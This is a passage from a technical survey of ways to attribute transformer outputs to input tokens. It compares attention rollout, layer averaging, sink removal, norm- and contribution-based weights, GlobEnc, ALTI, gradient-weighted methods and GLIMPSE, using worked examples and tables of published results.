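At the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. This supports the idea that late attention weights refer to mixtures of tokens and need to be traced back to the input. The correlations vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow at layer 6. When Abnar and Zuidema used input gradients instead of blank-out, the gap at layer 6 was smaller: 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

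But in this model, the raw weights of the first layer, at 0.69, did almost as well as the full rollout.

At layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the identity matrix, which raises the score of [CLS] itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The drop from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout must therefore come entirely from [CLS]. The part of the score that stays at [CLS] through residual connections alone halves with each layer, from 1/2 at layer 1 to 1/64 at layer 6. Some of rollout's improvement with depth may therefore come from this artefact fading rather than from better tracing.

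The results were much weaker on DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Across 100 texts, the correlation with input gradients at the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Multiplying helped slightly, but all three correlated only weakly with the gradients.

Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with attention from single layers. Their results show that tracing attention back through the layers is better than reading a late layer alone, but not that it is better than averaging over all layers.

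### The average as one part of the product

Averaging and rollout look like rival methods, but the average is a component of the product. At each layer, a route from the read-out position down to the input either takes an attention step, to the same or another position, or follows the residual connection. Multiplying out the product sorts the routes by their number of attention steps:

$$R = \frac{1}{2^L}\Big(I + \sum_{l} W^l + \sum_{l<m} W^m W^l + \dots + W^L\cdots W^1\Big)$$

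The second term in the brackets is the sum of the attention matrices over all layers, so its row at the read-out position is proportional to the layer average. Averaging therefore amounts to keeping only the routes with exactly one attention step. In the two-layer example, the scores divide as follows:

| Attention steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
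| 2 | 0.2075 | 0.0225 | 0.02 |
| Rollout (total) | 0.2575 | 0.2475 | 0.495 |

The one-step row is half the layer average. Token 1 overtakes token 2 only because of the two-step routes.

In deep models, one-step routes contribute almost nothing to the product. Each layer gives equal weight to attention and the residual connection, so a typical route through $L$ layers takes about $L/2$ attention steps, and one-step routes have only $L/2^L$ of the total weight. In a 32-layer model such as Llama 3 8B, the typical number of steps is 16. Routes with 11 to 21 steps have 95% of the weight, and one-step routes have less than one hundred-millionth. Rollout and averaging therefore describe almost entirely separate sets of routes through such a model.

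The value of ½ assumes that the attention output is as large as the vector it is added to. If attention instead contributes a share $\lambda$ at every layer, the matrices become $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda W^l$, and a route takes $\lambda L$ attention steps on average. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest a share much smaller than ½, since only 18.8% of an attention block's output in BERT-base came from other positions.

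With $\lambda = 0.188$ and 12 layers, the average route has between two and three attention steps, compared with six under the ½ rule. One-step routes hold about 23% of the weight instead of 0.3%.

This choice can change the ranking. In the two-layer example, token 1 scores higher than token 2 only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.49. At 0.188, token 2 scores more than twice as much as token 1. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight that moves does so only once, and the ranking of the other tokens approaches their ranking in the layer average. The average is therefore the limiting case for a model whose layers change their vectors very little.

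Without the identity matrix, only the last term remains, which represents the routes that take an attention step in all 12 layers. Mylonas and colleagues apparently tested this version of the multiplication on BERT.

### Why products favour the first tokens in a decoder

Abnar and Zuidema studied only encoders and warned against applying their methods unchanged to decoders. In a decoder, every position can attend to the first token, but few can attend to a late one, so both rollout and flow are biased towards the start of the text. They recommended first correcting for how many positions can attend to each token.

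Metzger and colleagues proposed such a correction for flow. They sensibly require that every token get the same score, wherever it stands, if all attention weights are equal. But the position of the input token cancels out in their published formula, so dividing by the correction scales all the scores for one prediction by the same factor and does not change their ranking.

When attention is multiplied through the layers, the bias grows with depth. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a decoder made only of attention layers, the product of the attention matrices converges to putting all its weight on the first token. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Every other position gives it at least a small share in each layer, because a softmax never produces exactly zero. If that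 share is always at least $\varepsilon$, then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^L$ of the weight is still on other tokens after $L$ layers. The proof holds for any text, given some limits on the size of the learned matrices.

The convergence can be fast. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analysed a decoder in which every position attends equally to itself and all earlier ones, roughly what happens before training. For a long prompt, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. After $k$ attention steps from the last position, the weight at $x$ has the density

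$$\rho_k(x) = \frac{1}{(k-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{k-1}$$

After one step the density is flat, so the first tenth of the prompt gets 10% of the weight. By this formula, it gets 33% after two steps, 60% after three and 80% after four. After 16 steps, the typical number for a rollout of a 32-layer model, it gets nearly all the weight. The early tokens score this high even though attention in this model is uniform throughout.

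Residual connections counteract the drift by keeping weight at the last position, but by how much depends on $\lambda$. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured it layer by layer in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each layer, they used the length of the incoming vectors $X$, of the attention output $Z$ and of their sum:

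$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X+Z \rVert + \lVert Z \rVert - \lVert X \rVert}{2\,\lVert X+Z \rVert}$$

This averages how much attention adds to the total length when it is added before the incoming vectors and when it is added after them. If the incoming vectors have length 10 and the attention output has length 2 at right angles to them, $\lambda$ is about 0.11.

Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared three products that used the same attention matrices, with $\lambda$ set to 1 (no residual connection), to ½ or to the measured values. They tested how well each product predicted each position's average influence on the next word, which they measured with gradients over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. Their error measure is the average distance that weight would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, divided by the length of the text.

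Across three collections of texts, the average error was 0.62 with no residual connection, 0.60 with the ½ rule and 0.09 with the measured values, so the identity matrix at its usual weight corrected almost none of the drift. Replacing gradients with blank-out gave nearly the same errors. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the ½ rule did almost as well as the measured values in three of the ten models but far worse in most of the others.

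The experiment looks at positions averaged over many texts, not at which words mattered in a single text, and it uses matrices simplified for that purpose. A product with the right $\lambda$ could still rank the words of a particular prompt badly. But a product that puts most of its weight in the wrong part of the text is a poor starting point.

Attention sinks make the problem worse. If every position gives the first token 80% of its attention in each of 20 layers, the ½ rule moves 40% of the remaining weight to the first token at every layer. After the last layer, all the other tokens together have less than 0.004% of the weight, compared with 20% under the layer average.

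Dropping the first token from the results helps more than this suggests. In each layer, 0.5 of the weight follows the residual connection and 0.1 takes an attention step that avoids the sink, a ratio of five to one. The remaining tokens therefore have the same ranking as in a rollout without the sink and with $\lambda = 1/6$. Routes in that rollout would average between three and four attention steps over 20 layers, instead of ten.

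### Separating short routes from long ones

In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used the expansion to examine short and long routes separately. They defined order-level attention of order $k$ as the average over all routes with exactly $k$ attention steps, so the first order is the layer average. They started by observing that rollout produced almost the same picture for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens such as Llama's beginning-of-sequence marker. These sinks were weakest in the first order and stronger in the second.

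To measure how distinctive the attention maps were, they trained an image classifier to recognise which text had produced a given map, then tested it on maps of the same texts from a model whose maps it had not seen in training. For the decoder Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier identified the text 27.9% of the time from rollout (the full product), 52.6% from the first order, 67.1% from the second and 76.5% from the third. For the encoder Electra-base, the figures were 13.6%, 95.2%, 76.3% and 58.1%. Short routes were more specific to the text than the full product in both models, but the third order worked best for Qwen and the first for Electra.

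Liang and colleagues also trained a parser to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, using only an attention map and not the words themselves. The table gives the percentage of words for which the prediction was correct.

| Model | Rollout | First order (layer average) | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 46.2 | 81.3 | 72.9 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 50.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 55.2 |
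| Gemma 2 2B | 44.2 | 62.3 | 57.3 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8 | 63.0 | 58.9 | 51.0 |

The layer average contained the most syntactic information in all four models. The two experiments show that most of what distinguishes one text from another is in the short routes, to which a 32-layer rollout gives almost no weight. Neither experiment measures faithfulness, because a map can reflect grammar well without showing which tokens caused an output.

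Averaging works better than multiplying for finding where the read-out position itself collected information, provided the positions it attended to still held mainly their own content. It fails when one position gathers information and another later picks it up from there. In "The acting was not good", for example, the vector at "good" may already contain information from "not" when the read-out position attends to it. Averaging gives credit only to "good", while multiplying can pass some of it on to "not". Multiplying is most useful for shallow encoders, where routes are short and no causal mask favours the first token. The ½ rule is hard to justify in a deep decoder.

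A compromise is to include indirect routes but stop after two or three attention steps. This costs little more than rollout. Start with a row vector $v_0$ that is 1 at the read-out position and 0 elsewhere, set $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ to zero, and work down from the top layer, updating the highest order first:

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k + v_{k-1}W^l$$

At the end, $v_1$ is the sum of the attention weights over layers, $v_2$ contains all routes with two attention steps, and so on. The user still has to choose how much each order counts, and a measured $\lambda$ is a more principled basis for that choice than ½.

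### Multiplying only the read-out weights

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also multiply through the layers, but they do not trace indirect routes. Their Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) rewards tokens that receive strong attention from the read-out position in layer after layer. For each input token and layer, it takes the largest weight from any head, adds a minimum value so that one weak layer cannot erase the token, and multiplies the results:

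$$C_i = \prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\alpha \max_h a_{r,i}^{\,l,h} + 1 - \alpha\Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

Before taking the maximum, MACS spreads any attention to earlier words of the answer evenly over the input tokens. Finally, it converts each score to a number of standard deviations from the mean, which does not affect the ranking.

Like the average, MACS uses only the rows at the read-out position. In the two-layer example, tokens 2 and 3 each have a weight of 0.1 in one layer and 0.8 in the other, in opposite orders, so both score $0.28 \times 0.84 \approx 0.24$. A token with a weight of 0.45 in both layers would have the same average but a higher MACS score, $0.56^2 \approx 0.31$. Token 1 still ranks last, with 0.08, because MACS never uses the row containing position 2's attention to token 1.

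Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1 8B with 350 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer. Their main measure was the area under a precision-recall curve, which shows how highly a method ranked the answer's tokens within the passage and equals 1 if they all come first. They also masked up to 20% of the passage's tokens and compared the model's new output with the original. The last column shows how much more similar the output was to the original when they masked the lowest-ranked tokens than when they masked the highest-ranked ones, so higher is better.

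| Method | Finding the answer tokens | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect, and AttnLRP passes relevance backwards from the output to the input. MACS and AttnLRP performed about equally well, since their confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. Rollout was barely better than chance at finding the answer, although masking its top tokens had some effect.

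The first column overstates how well a user would do. Each method produces new scores for every word the model generates, and Lan and colleagues counted only the step at which the method ranked the answer tokens best. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't pick that step. Counting only the best step also favours methods whose rankings change a lot from step to step, since they have more chances of a good one. In 98% of cases, the best step for MACS came before the model started writing the answer, so MACS was not simply detecting words as the model copied them.

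The experiment did not include a plain layer average, but variants of MACS come close to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking:

$$\ln C_i = L\ln(1-\alpha) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,m_i^l\Big)$$

where $m_i^l$ is the largest weight for token $i$ in layer $l$. When $\alpha$ is 0.2, the fraction in the brackets is 0.25, and the logarithm is almost a straight line for weights between 0 and 1. The ranking is then nearly that of the ordinary sum over layers. This version scored 0.599, compared with 0.601 for the standard one. Rewarding consistency across layers therefore made almost no difference, and averaging the head maxima over layers would probably have worked just as well.

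Another variant kept $\alpha$ at 0.8 but replaced the maximum over heads with the mean, which reduced the score to 0.570. The passages here average 169 tokens, and at that length most mean weights are below 0.01, where the logarithm is again almost linear. This variant should therefore rank most tokens much as the plain layer average does. If so, the plain average would have found the answer tokens about as well as AttnLRP and nearly four times as well as rollout, but only a direct test could confirm this.

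Rollout also used more memory than MACS. When Lan and colleagues had the model summarise news articles of up to 3,936 tokens, MACS raised peak memory use from 16 to 18 gigabytes and slowed generation by about a quarter. Rollout, which needs the full attention matrices, used 43 gigabytes on the articles it could process before running out of memory.

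## Correcting attention weights before combining them

Averaging and multiplying both use the raw attention weights. Many methods first adjust the weights to better reflect what each head did, then combine the layers. The simplest adjustment removes the attention sink. Others account for the length and direction of the vectors a head adds, or for how those vectors affect a particular output.

### Removing the attention sink

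Suppose the first token of a prompt is a sink. An early layer gives it 10% of its attention and a middle layer gives it 90%. Two other tokens, X and Y, get these weights:

| | First token | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Middle layer | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.1375 |
| Early layer, rescaled without the sink | – | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Middle layer, rescaled without the sink | – | 0.6 | 0.05 |
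| Average after rescaling | – | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The plain average ranks Y above X by almost two to one. If the user deletes the sink and rescales each layer so that its remaining weights sum to 1, X leads by exactly two to one. The rescaling causes the reversal, because deleting the sink alone leaves the other tokens in the same order. Rescaling divides a layer's weights by $1-s$, where $s$ is the sink's share, so it multiplies the early layer's weights by 1.1 and the middle layer's by 10. The result is a weighted average in which the middle layer counts nine times as much as the early one.

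Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, applied this correction to a model that names objects in images. They averaged the heads within each layer, set all attention to the beginning-of-sequence marker to zero, rescaled each row and then averaged over layers. They describe zeroing the marker as common practice. Averaging the heads before rescaling gives less weight to heads that attend mostly to the marker. If one head gives the marker 0.9 of its attention and another gives it 0.1, the first head supplies only 10% of the layer's remaining weight. Rescaling each head before averaging would raise its share to 50%.

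*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide how much each token of a response should count in training. It makes a milder correction, resetting the first few tokens to the average weight. In a 100-token response with five such tokens, each of the five gets 0.01 and the other 95 share the remaining 0.95. Those 95 weights all change by the same factor, so they stay in the same order.

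The argument for rescaling is that a sink takes only the attention a head doesn't need, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains, so the small remaining weights still show which words the head selected. A plain average gives those words very little influence in the middle layers, where sinks are usually strongest.

The case against is that a head with a large sink share usually adds little to the residual stream. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. Write $u_j$, as before, for the vector that position $j$ would add through a head if it received all of that head's attention. The combined length of what all tokens except the sink add is then roughly

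$$\Big\lVert \sum_{j>1} a_{r,j}\,u_j \Big\rVert \approx \kappa\,(1-s)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant for each head. In most layers this straight line typically explained more than 70% of the variance. At a sink share of 0.9, the other tokens together add only a ninth of what they add at 0.1. Rescaling cancels this decline exactly, so a head that does almost nothing counts as much as a fully active one.

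Two other experiments support this objection. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a single head on a task in which it had to output nothing for flagged tokens and reproduce the others. The head learned to send the flagged tokens' attention to a sink whose value vector shrank towards zero. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed one head at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing the heads with the strongest sinks consistently made little difference to accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But removing one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other, and a head that is inactive on exam questions may be active on other texts.

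Whether X or Y matters more depends on how much each layer adds per unit of attention. If both layers add the same amount, the plain average is right and Y matters more. X matters more only if a unit of attention in the middle layer has more than 3.3 times the effect of one in the early layer, and full rescaling assumes it has nine times the effect. We can't determine the actual ratio from the attention weights, because it depends on the vectors they multiply.

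A compromise is to leave out the idle heads before rescaling the rest. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tests for such heads by measuring the length of each head's output vector, for example at the last token, and comparing it with a threshold. This requires the model's internal vectors as well as its attention weights, but it avoids amplifying heads that contribute little.

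Users also have to decide which tokens are sinks. Cunningham and Cirone treated a token as a sink if its vector pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the beginning-of-sequence marker. They found several sinks in Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, so deleting only the first token would leave the others. If a prompt has no beginning-of-sequence marker, the sink may be its first real word, and deleting it could remove a word that matters.

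### The length and direction of what a head adds

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector corrects for sinks without a special rule. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.05 scores 0.045. A word with a weight of 0.06 and a vector of length 1 scores 0.06, so it ranks higher.

Goro Kobayashi's group introduced this norm-based analysis in 2020 and has extended it since, most recently in Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. For one layer, the size of position $j$'s contribution at the read-out position $r$ is

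$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a_{r,j}^{\,l,h}\,u_j^{\,l,h} \Big\rVert$$

Adding the heads' vectors before measuring the length lets vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. In a test by Maiorca and colleagues, the correction also brought a simple sum over layers closer to the tokens' measured influence.

Length says nothing about direction, though, and a long vector may work against the rest of the layer's output. Cunningham and Cirone therefore measure how far each token's vector extends along the direction of the total output $o$:

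$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot a_j u_j}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = a_j\,\frac{\lVert u_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert}\,\cos(o, u_j)$$

The contribution weights $c_j$ add up to 1 and are negative for tokens that oppose the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token had an average attention weight of 0.708 but an average contribution weight of only 0.142. In the 1B model, the values were 0.632 and 0.243. The published table gives identical figures for the 3B and 8B models, so one of those two rows may be a copying error.

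The contribution weight is defined as the product of attention, vector length and direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens other than the first. Adding vector length raised this to 58%, and adding direction instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%. Because the contribution weight is calculated from these three factors, the figures show which factor varies most but don't test the measure itself.

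A better test is to remove tokens and see how this affects the model. Cunningham and Cirone set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. On maths problems, contribution weights were best at identifying both necessary and unnecessary tokens, followed by attention multiplied by vector length, then raw attention.

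This test ranked the tokens separately in each layer. When Cunningham and Cirone used one ranking for all layers, the results became unstable in the models with several sinks, and the advantage of contribution weights shrank. Some layers affect the output much more than others, so the same weight can mean different things in different layers. An average of corrected weights therefore still depends on how much each layer counts.

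The experiments also show that attention sinks do more than absorb surplus attention. Their value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, whereas the other tokens' vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. The model's predictions got steadily worse as Cunningham and Cirone shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small, uninformative weights. It is still reasonable to leave the sink out of a list of important words, because the sink carries no content, but doing so omits part of what the heads do.

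### Including the residual stream

Correcting the weights also requires comparing what attention adds to a position with what that position already holds. Rollout weights the two equally, but in BERT-base, Kobayashi's group found that other positions contributed less than a quarter as much to a position's representation as the position itself did.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tests how much this and other corrections matter. Its method splits a layer's output at each position into one vector per source position, accounting for the residual connections and both normalisation steps. The lengths of these vectors form a matrix for each layer. GlobEnc multiplies the matrices through the layers as rollout does, but doesn't add an identity matrix because the residual connections are already included. The paper compares several versions of the method on BERT by the rank correlation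 between their scores and gradient times input.

| What each layer's matrix contains | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share of ½ (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual share of ½ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with the actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
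| The same, plus the first normalisation only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Both the vector lengths and the correct residual share made a large difference, and neither was enough alone. Including only one of the two normalisation steps was worse than including neither, so describing a layer more completely doesn't necessarily make the description more accurate.

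Ferrando and colleagues took direction into account as well in a method called ALTI. Let $y_i$ be the output of the attention block at position $i$, including the residual connection and normalisation, and let $t_{i,j}$ be the part that comes from position $j$. ALTI gives more credit to parts that lie close to the whole:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{i,j} \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{i,k} \rVert_1\right)}$$

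$\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose it over the usual Euclidean length because a few entries in transformer vectors are extremely large, and squaring them makes them dominate. They then multiply the matrices through the layers, as in GlobEnc.

The three measures can disagree even with only two tokens. Suppose token P contributes the vector (3, 0) and token Q contributes (−1, 1), so the total is (2, 1).

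| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Length, as a share of the two lengths | 68% | 32% |
| Contribution weight | 120% | −20% |
| ALTI | 100% | 0% |

Measuring by length makes Q look about half as important as P, although Q mostly works against the result. The contribution weight shows this opposition, while ALTI scores Q as irrelevant.

To test ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of each text's tokens, starting with those ranked highest, and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall suggests a more faithful ranking. These are the results for BERT, with a verb-number task in the last column:

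| Method | Film review sentences | Business reviews | Full film reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI also did best on RoBERTa and DistilBERT. GlobEnc agreed closely with gradient times input but did worse than Integrated Gradients on three of the four tasks. Agreement with one gradient method is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well when tokens are removed. Neither study tested a plain layer average, so the results show that correcting a product of attention matrices helps, but not how much the same corrections would improve an average. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc and its successor, DecompX, to decide which tokens to cut from long prompts.

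### Including the feed-forward blocks

GlobEnc and ALTI both leave out the feed-forward network. This network processes each position separately, but the vector it receives is already a mixture of several tokens, so it can strengthen one token's contribution and weaken another's.

The feed-forward block's output is hard to divide among the tokens because its function $g$ is non-linear, so $g(a+b)$ generally differs from $g(a)+g(b)$. Kobayashi and colleagues' 2024 method divides the output of $g$ using Integrated Gradients, applied separately to each entry of the vector. The parts always add up to the actual output. For example, suppose $g$ is the common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If two tokens supply 3 and −1, the output is 2, and the tokens get credits of 3 and −1. If they supply 1 and −2, the output is 0 and neither gets credit.

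Kobayashi and colleagues then compared maps of token contributions before and after each component. The feed-forward network changed the ranking of contributions moderately, with one minus the rank correlation averaging 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation had a larger effect, at 0.27 and 0.38. In BERT, the feed-forward network's effect was strongest in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. It often strengthened links between pieces of one word or parts of a fixed expression, such as "soap" and "opera".

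The residual connection and normalisation around the feed-forward network partly cancelled its effect. This may explain why methods that ignore feed-forward blocks still do reasonably well. However, the decoders in the study had only about 120 million parameters, and small changes in each layer could add up over many layers.

### Tracing contributions to one output word

The corrections so far don't depend on which output is being explained. GPT-2 can continue "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" or "have". The attention weights are the same whichever word the user asks about, so a plain average gives one list of scores for both. GlobEnc and ALTI have the same limitation.

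Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, add the output in a method called ALTI-Logit. For each layer, it takes the vector $t_{r,j}^{\,l}$ that attention brings from position $j$ to the read-out position. The dot product of this vector with the output word's column $w$ of the unembedding matrix gives the amount it adds to that word's logit. ALTI then divides this amount among the input tokens that position $j$ contains:

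$$s_i = \sum_l \sum_j \left(t_{r,j}^{\,l} \cdot w\right) M_{j,i}^{\,l-1}$$

Here $M_{j,i}^{\,l-1}$ is the share of input token $i$ in the vector at position $j$ before layer $l$. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to a word's logit, and an earlier token makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. That token's score is then $10 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = 6$.

If every position held only its own token, the scores would reduce to the direct contributions that justify averaging. Like the average, ALTI-Logit adds up what the read-out position collects in each layer. It uses a product only to work out what each position contained.

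Subtracting the scores for two words shows why the model preferred one over the other. GPT-2 gave "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and these contrastive scores correctly attributed the difference mainly to "report", the head of the subject. Gradient and erasure methods did not identify that word.

Ferrando and colleagues repeated this comparison on grammatical tests in which a known earlier word determines the right answer. ALTI-Logit and the simpler version that doesn't trace vectors back to the input both ranked that word higher than the gradient and erasure methods did. Tracing helped most when the decisive word was far from the prediction, particularly in subject-verb agreement. But these tests assume that the model relies on the word that determines the right answer. The scores also leave out what the feed-forward blocks add to the logit, which can be substantial.

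### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradients offer another way to include the output. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, build on a method called Grad-SAM, which stays very close to the layer average. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output $y$ with respect to that weight, and drops negative values. For the read-out position, this gives

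$$m_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} a_{r,i}^{\,l,h}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{r,i}^{\,l,h}}\right)$$

The chain rule shows what the gradient contributes:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{r,i}^{\,l,h}} = u_i^{\,l,h} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \tilde{x}_r^{\,l}}$$

The first factor is the vector that the attention weight multiplies. The second is the output's sensitivity to a change in the residual stream at that point, including the change's effects through later layers. A sink gets a low score because its vector is short, and so does a token whose vector later layers don't use. The gradient therefore achieves much of what the other corrections do, although it still treats position $i$ as if it held only word $i$.

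Eggen and colleagues tested several versions on BERT classifiers of film reviews and news articles. The version that uses the [CLS] row of this gradient-weighted average did about as well as SHAP, a standard method that runs the model many times on partly masked texts. The versions based on raw attention, including the plain average over heads and layers, did notably worse. This is unusually direct evidence that correcting attention weights improves a layer average.

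Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a relevance score at the chosen output and passes it backwards through the network. At each step, LRP divides a value's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 75% and 25% of the relevance. The total is meant to stay the same from the output to the input.

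Transformers make this difficult. If the two inputs to a residual connection are 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives them 1,000 and −999. Attention also multiplies weights by value vectors, and the usual rule credits each factor with the whole product, which doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance after both operations. They then form a matrix for each layer and multiply the matrices:

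$$\bar{A}^l = I + \text{mean}_h\left(\nabla A^{l,h} \odot R^{l,h}\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^L \cdots \bar{A}^1$$

In this formula, $\nabla A$ holds the gradients, $R$ holds the relevance scores of the attention weights, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The relevance in a layer totals 1 over all heads and pairs of positions, so most entries should be tiny compared with the 1s in the identity matrix. When they are, the product is close to the identity plus the sum of the layers' matrices, so the method resembles a weighted average over layers more than it resembles rollout.

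In the image-outlining test, this method classified 79.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.5% for rollout and 67.8% for the last layer's attention. Without the gradients, it classified 77.7% correctly, so most of the gain over rollout came from the relevance scores. The words it marked as important in film reviews also matched human annotators' choices most closely.

*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these corrections for image models. Its method multiplies attention weights by positive gradients and by a factor that measures how much each layer changes a vector's length and direction. It also uses separate matrices for the feed-forward blocks.

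### AttnLRP and GLIMPSE

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to attention. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reports that earlier versions of LRP lost or gained relevance at the softmax and produced unstable maps, and that AttnLRP reduces this problem. AttnLRP gives each input token a relevance score, so it leaves no attention matrices to combine. In Lan and colleagues' test, it performed about as well as MACS.

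Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, explains whole answers by models that take both images and text. It weights attention by positive gradients, as Grad-SAM does, and then gives each layer a weight:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{g_l\,s_l}{\sum_k g_k\,s_k}, \qquad s_l \propto e^{0.2\,l}$$

The factor $g_l$ is the total size of the layer's attention gradients, and $s_l$ favours later layers. By itself, $s_l$ would give the last ten layers of a deep model about 86% of the weight. GLIMPSE then updates a matrix of scores $R$, which starts as the identity, one layer at a time. With $E_l$ as the layer's gradient-weighted attention, rescaled so that each row adds up to 1, the update is

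$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_l E_l)R$$

GLIMPSE is close to a weighted layer average, although it looks like rollout. Its layer weights add up to 1, so each step is small. By this formula, routes with exactly one attention step supply at least 77% of the total weight of routes with at least one.

Shen compared methods on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, using questions about images in which people had marked the regions they looked at to find the answer. The second column gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and those regions. For the last two columns, Shen either deleted the 30% of image patches with the highest scores or restored them to a blurred image, and tracked the model's confidence in its answer. Low values are better for deletion and high values for restoration.

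| Method | Match with human attention | Deletion | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-averaged attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |

The two gradient-weighted rows use a later, simpler method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. With all layers included, it did worse than the uncorrected layer average on all three measures, so correcting the weights doesn't help if the way they are combined lets noise build up. Using only the last 12 layers solved most of the problem. SkipPLUS, a method for image models, also leaves out the first layers.

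Removing the preference for later layers hurt GLIMPSE most, lowering its match with human attention from 0.250 to −0.167. Removing the gradient-based layer weights lowered the match only to 0.213, and averaging the heads equally lowered it to 0.234. Shen made these comparisons only against human attention, so they don't show that later layers matter more to the model's answer. The best setting may also differ for text or for a model with a different depth.

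### What the methods cost and which outputs they distinguish

| Method | Extra work after the model's prediction | Different scores for different outputs | Can show evidence against an output |
|---|---|---|---|
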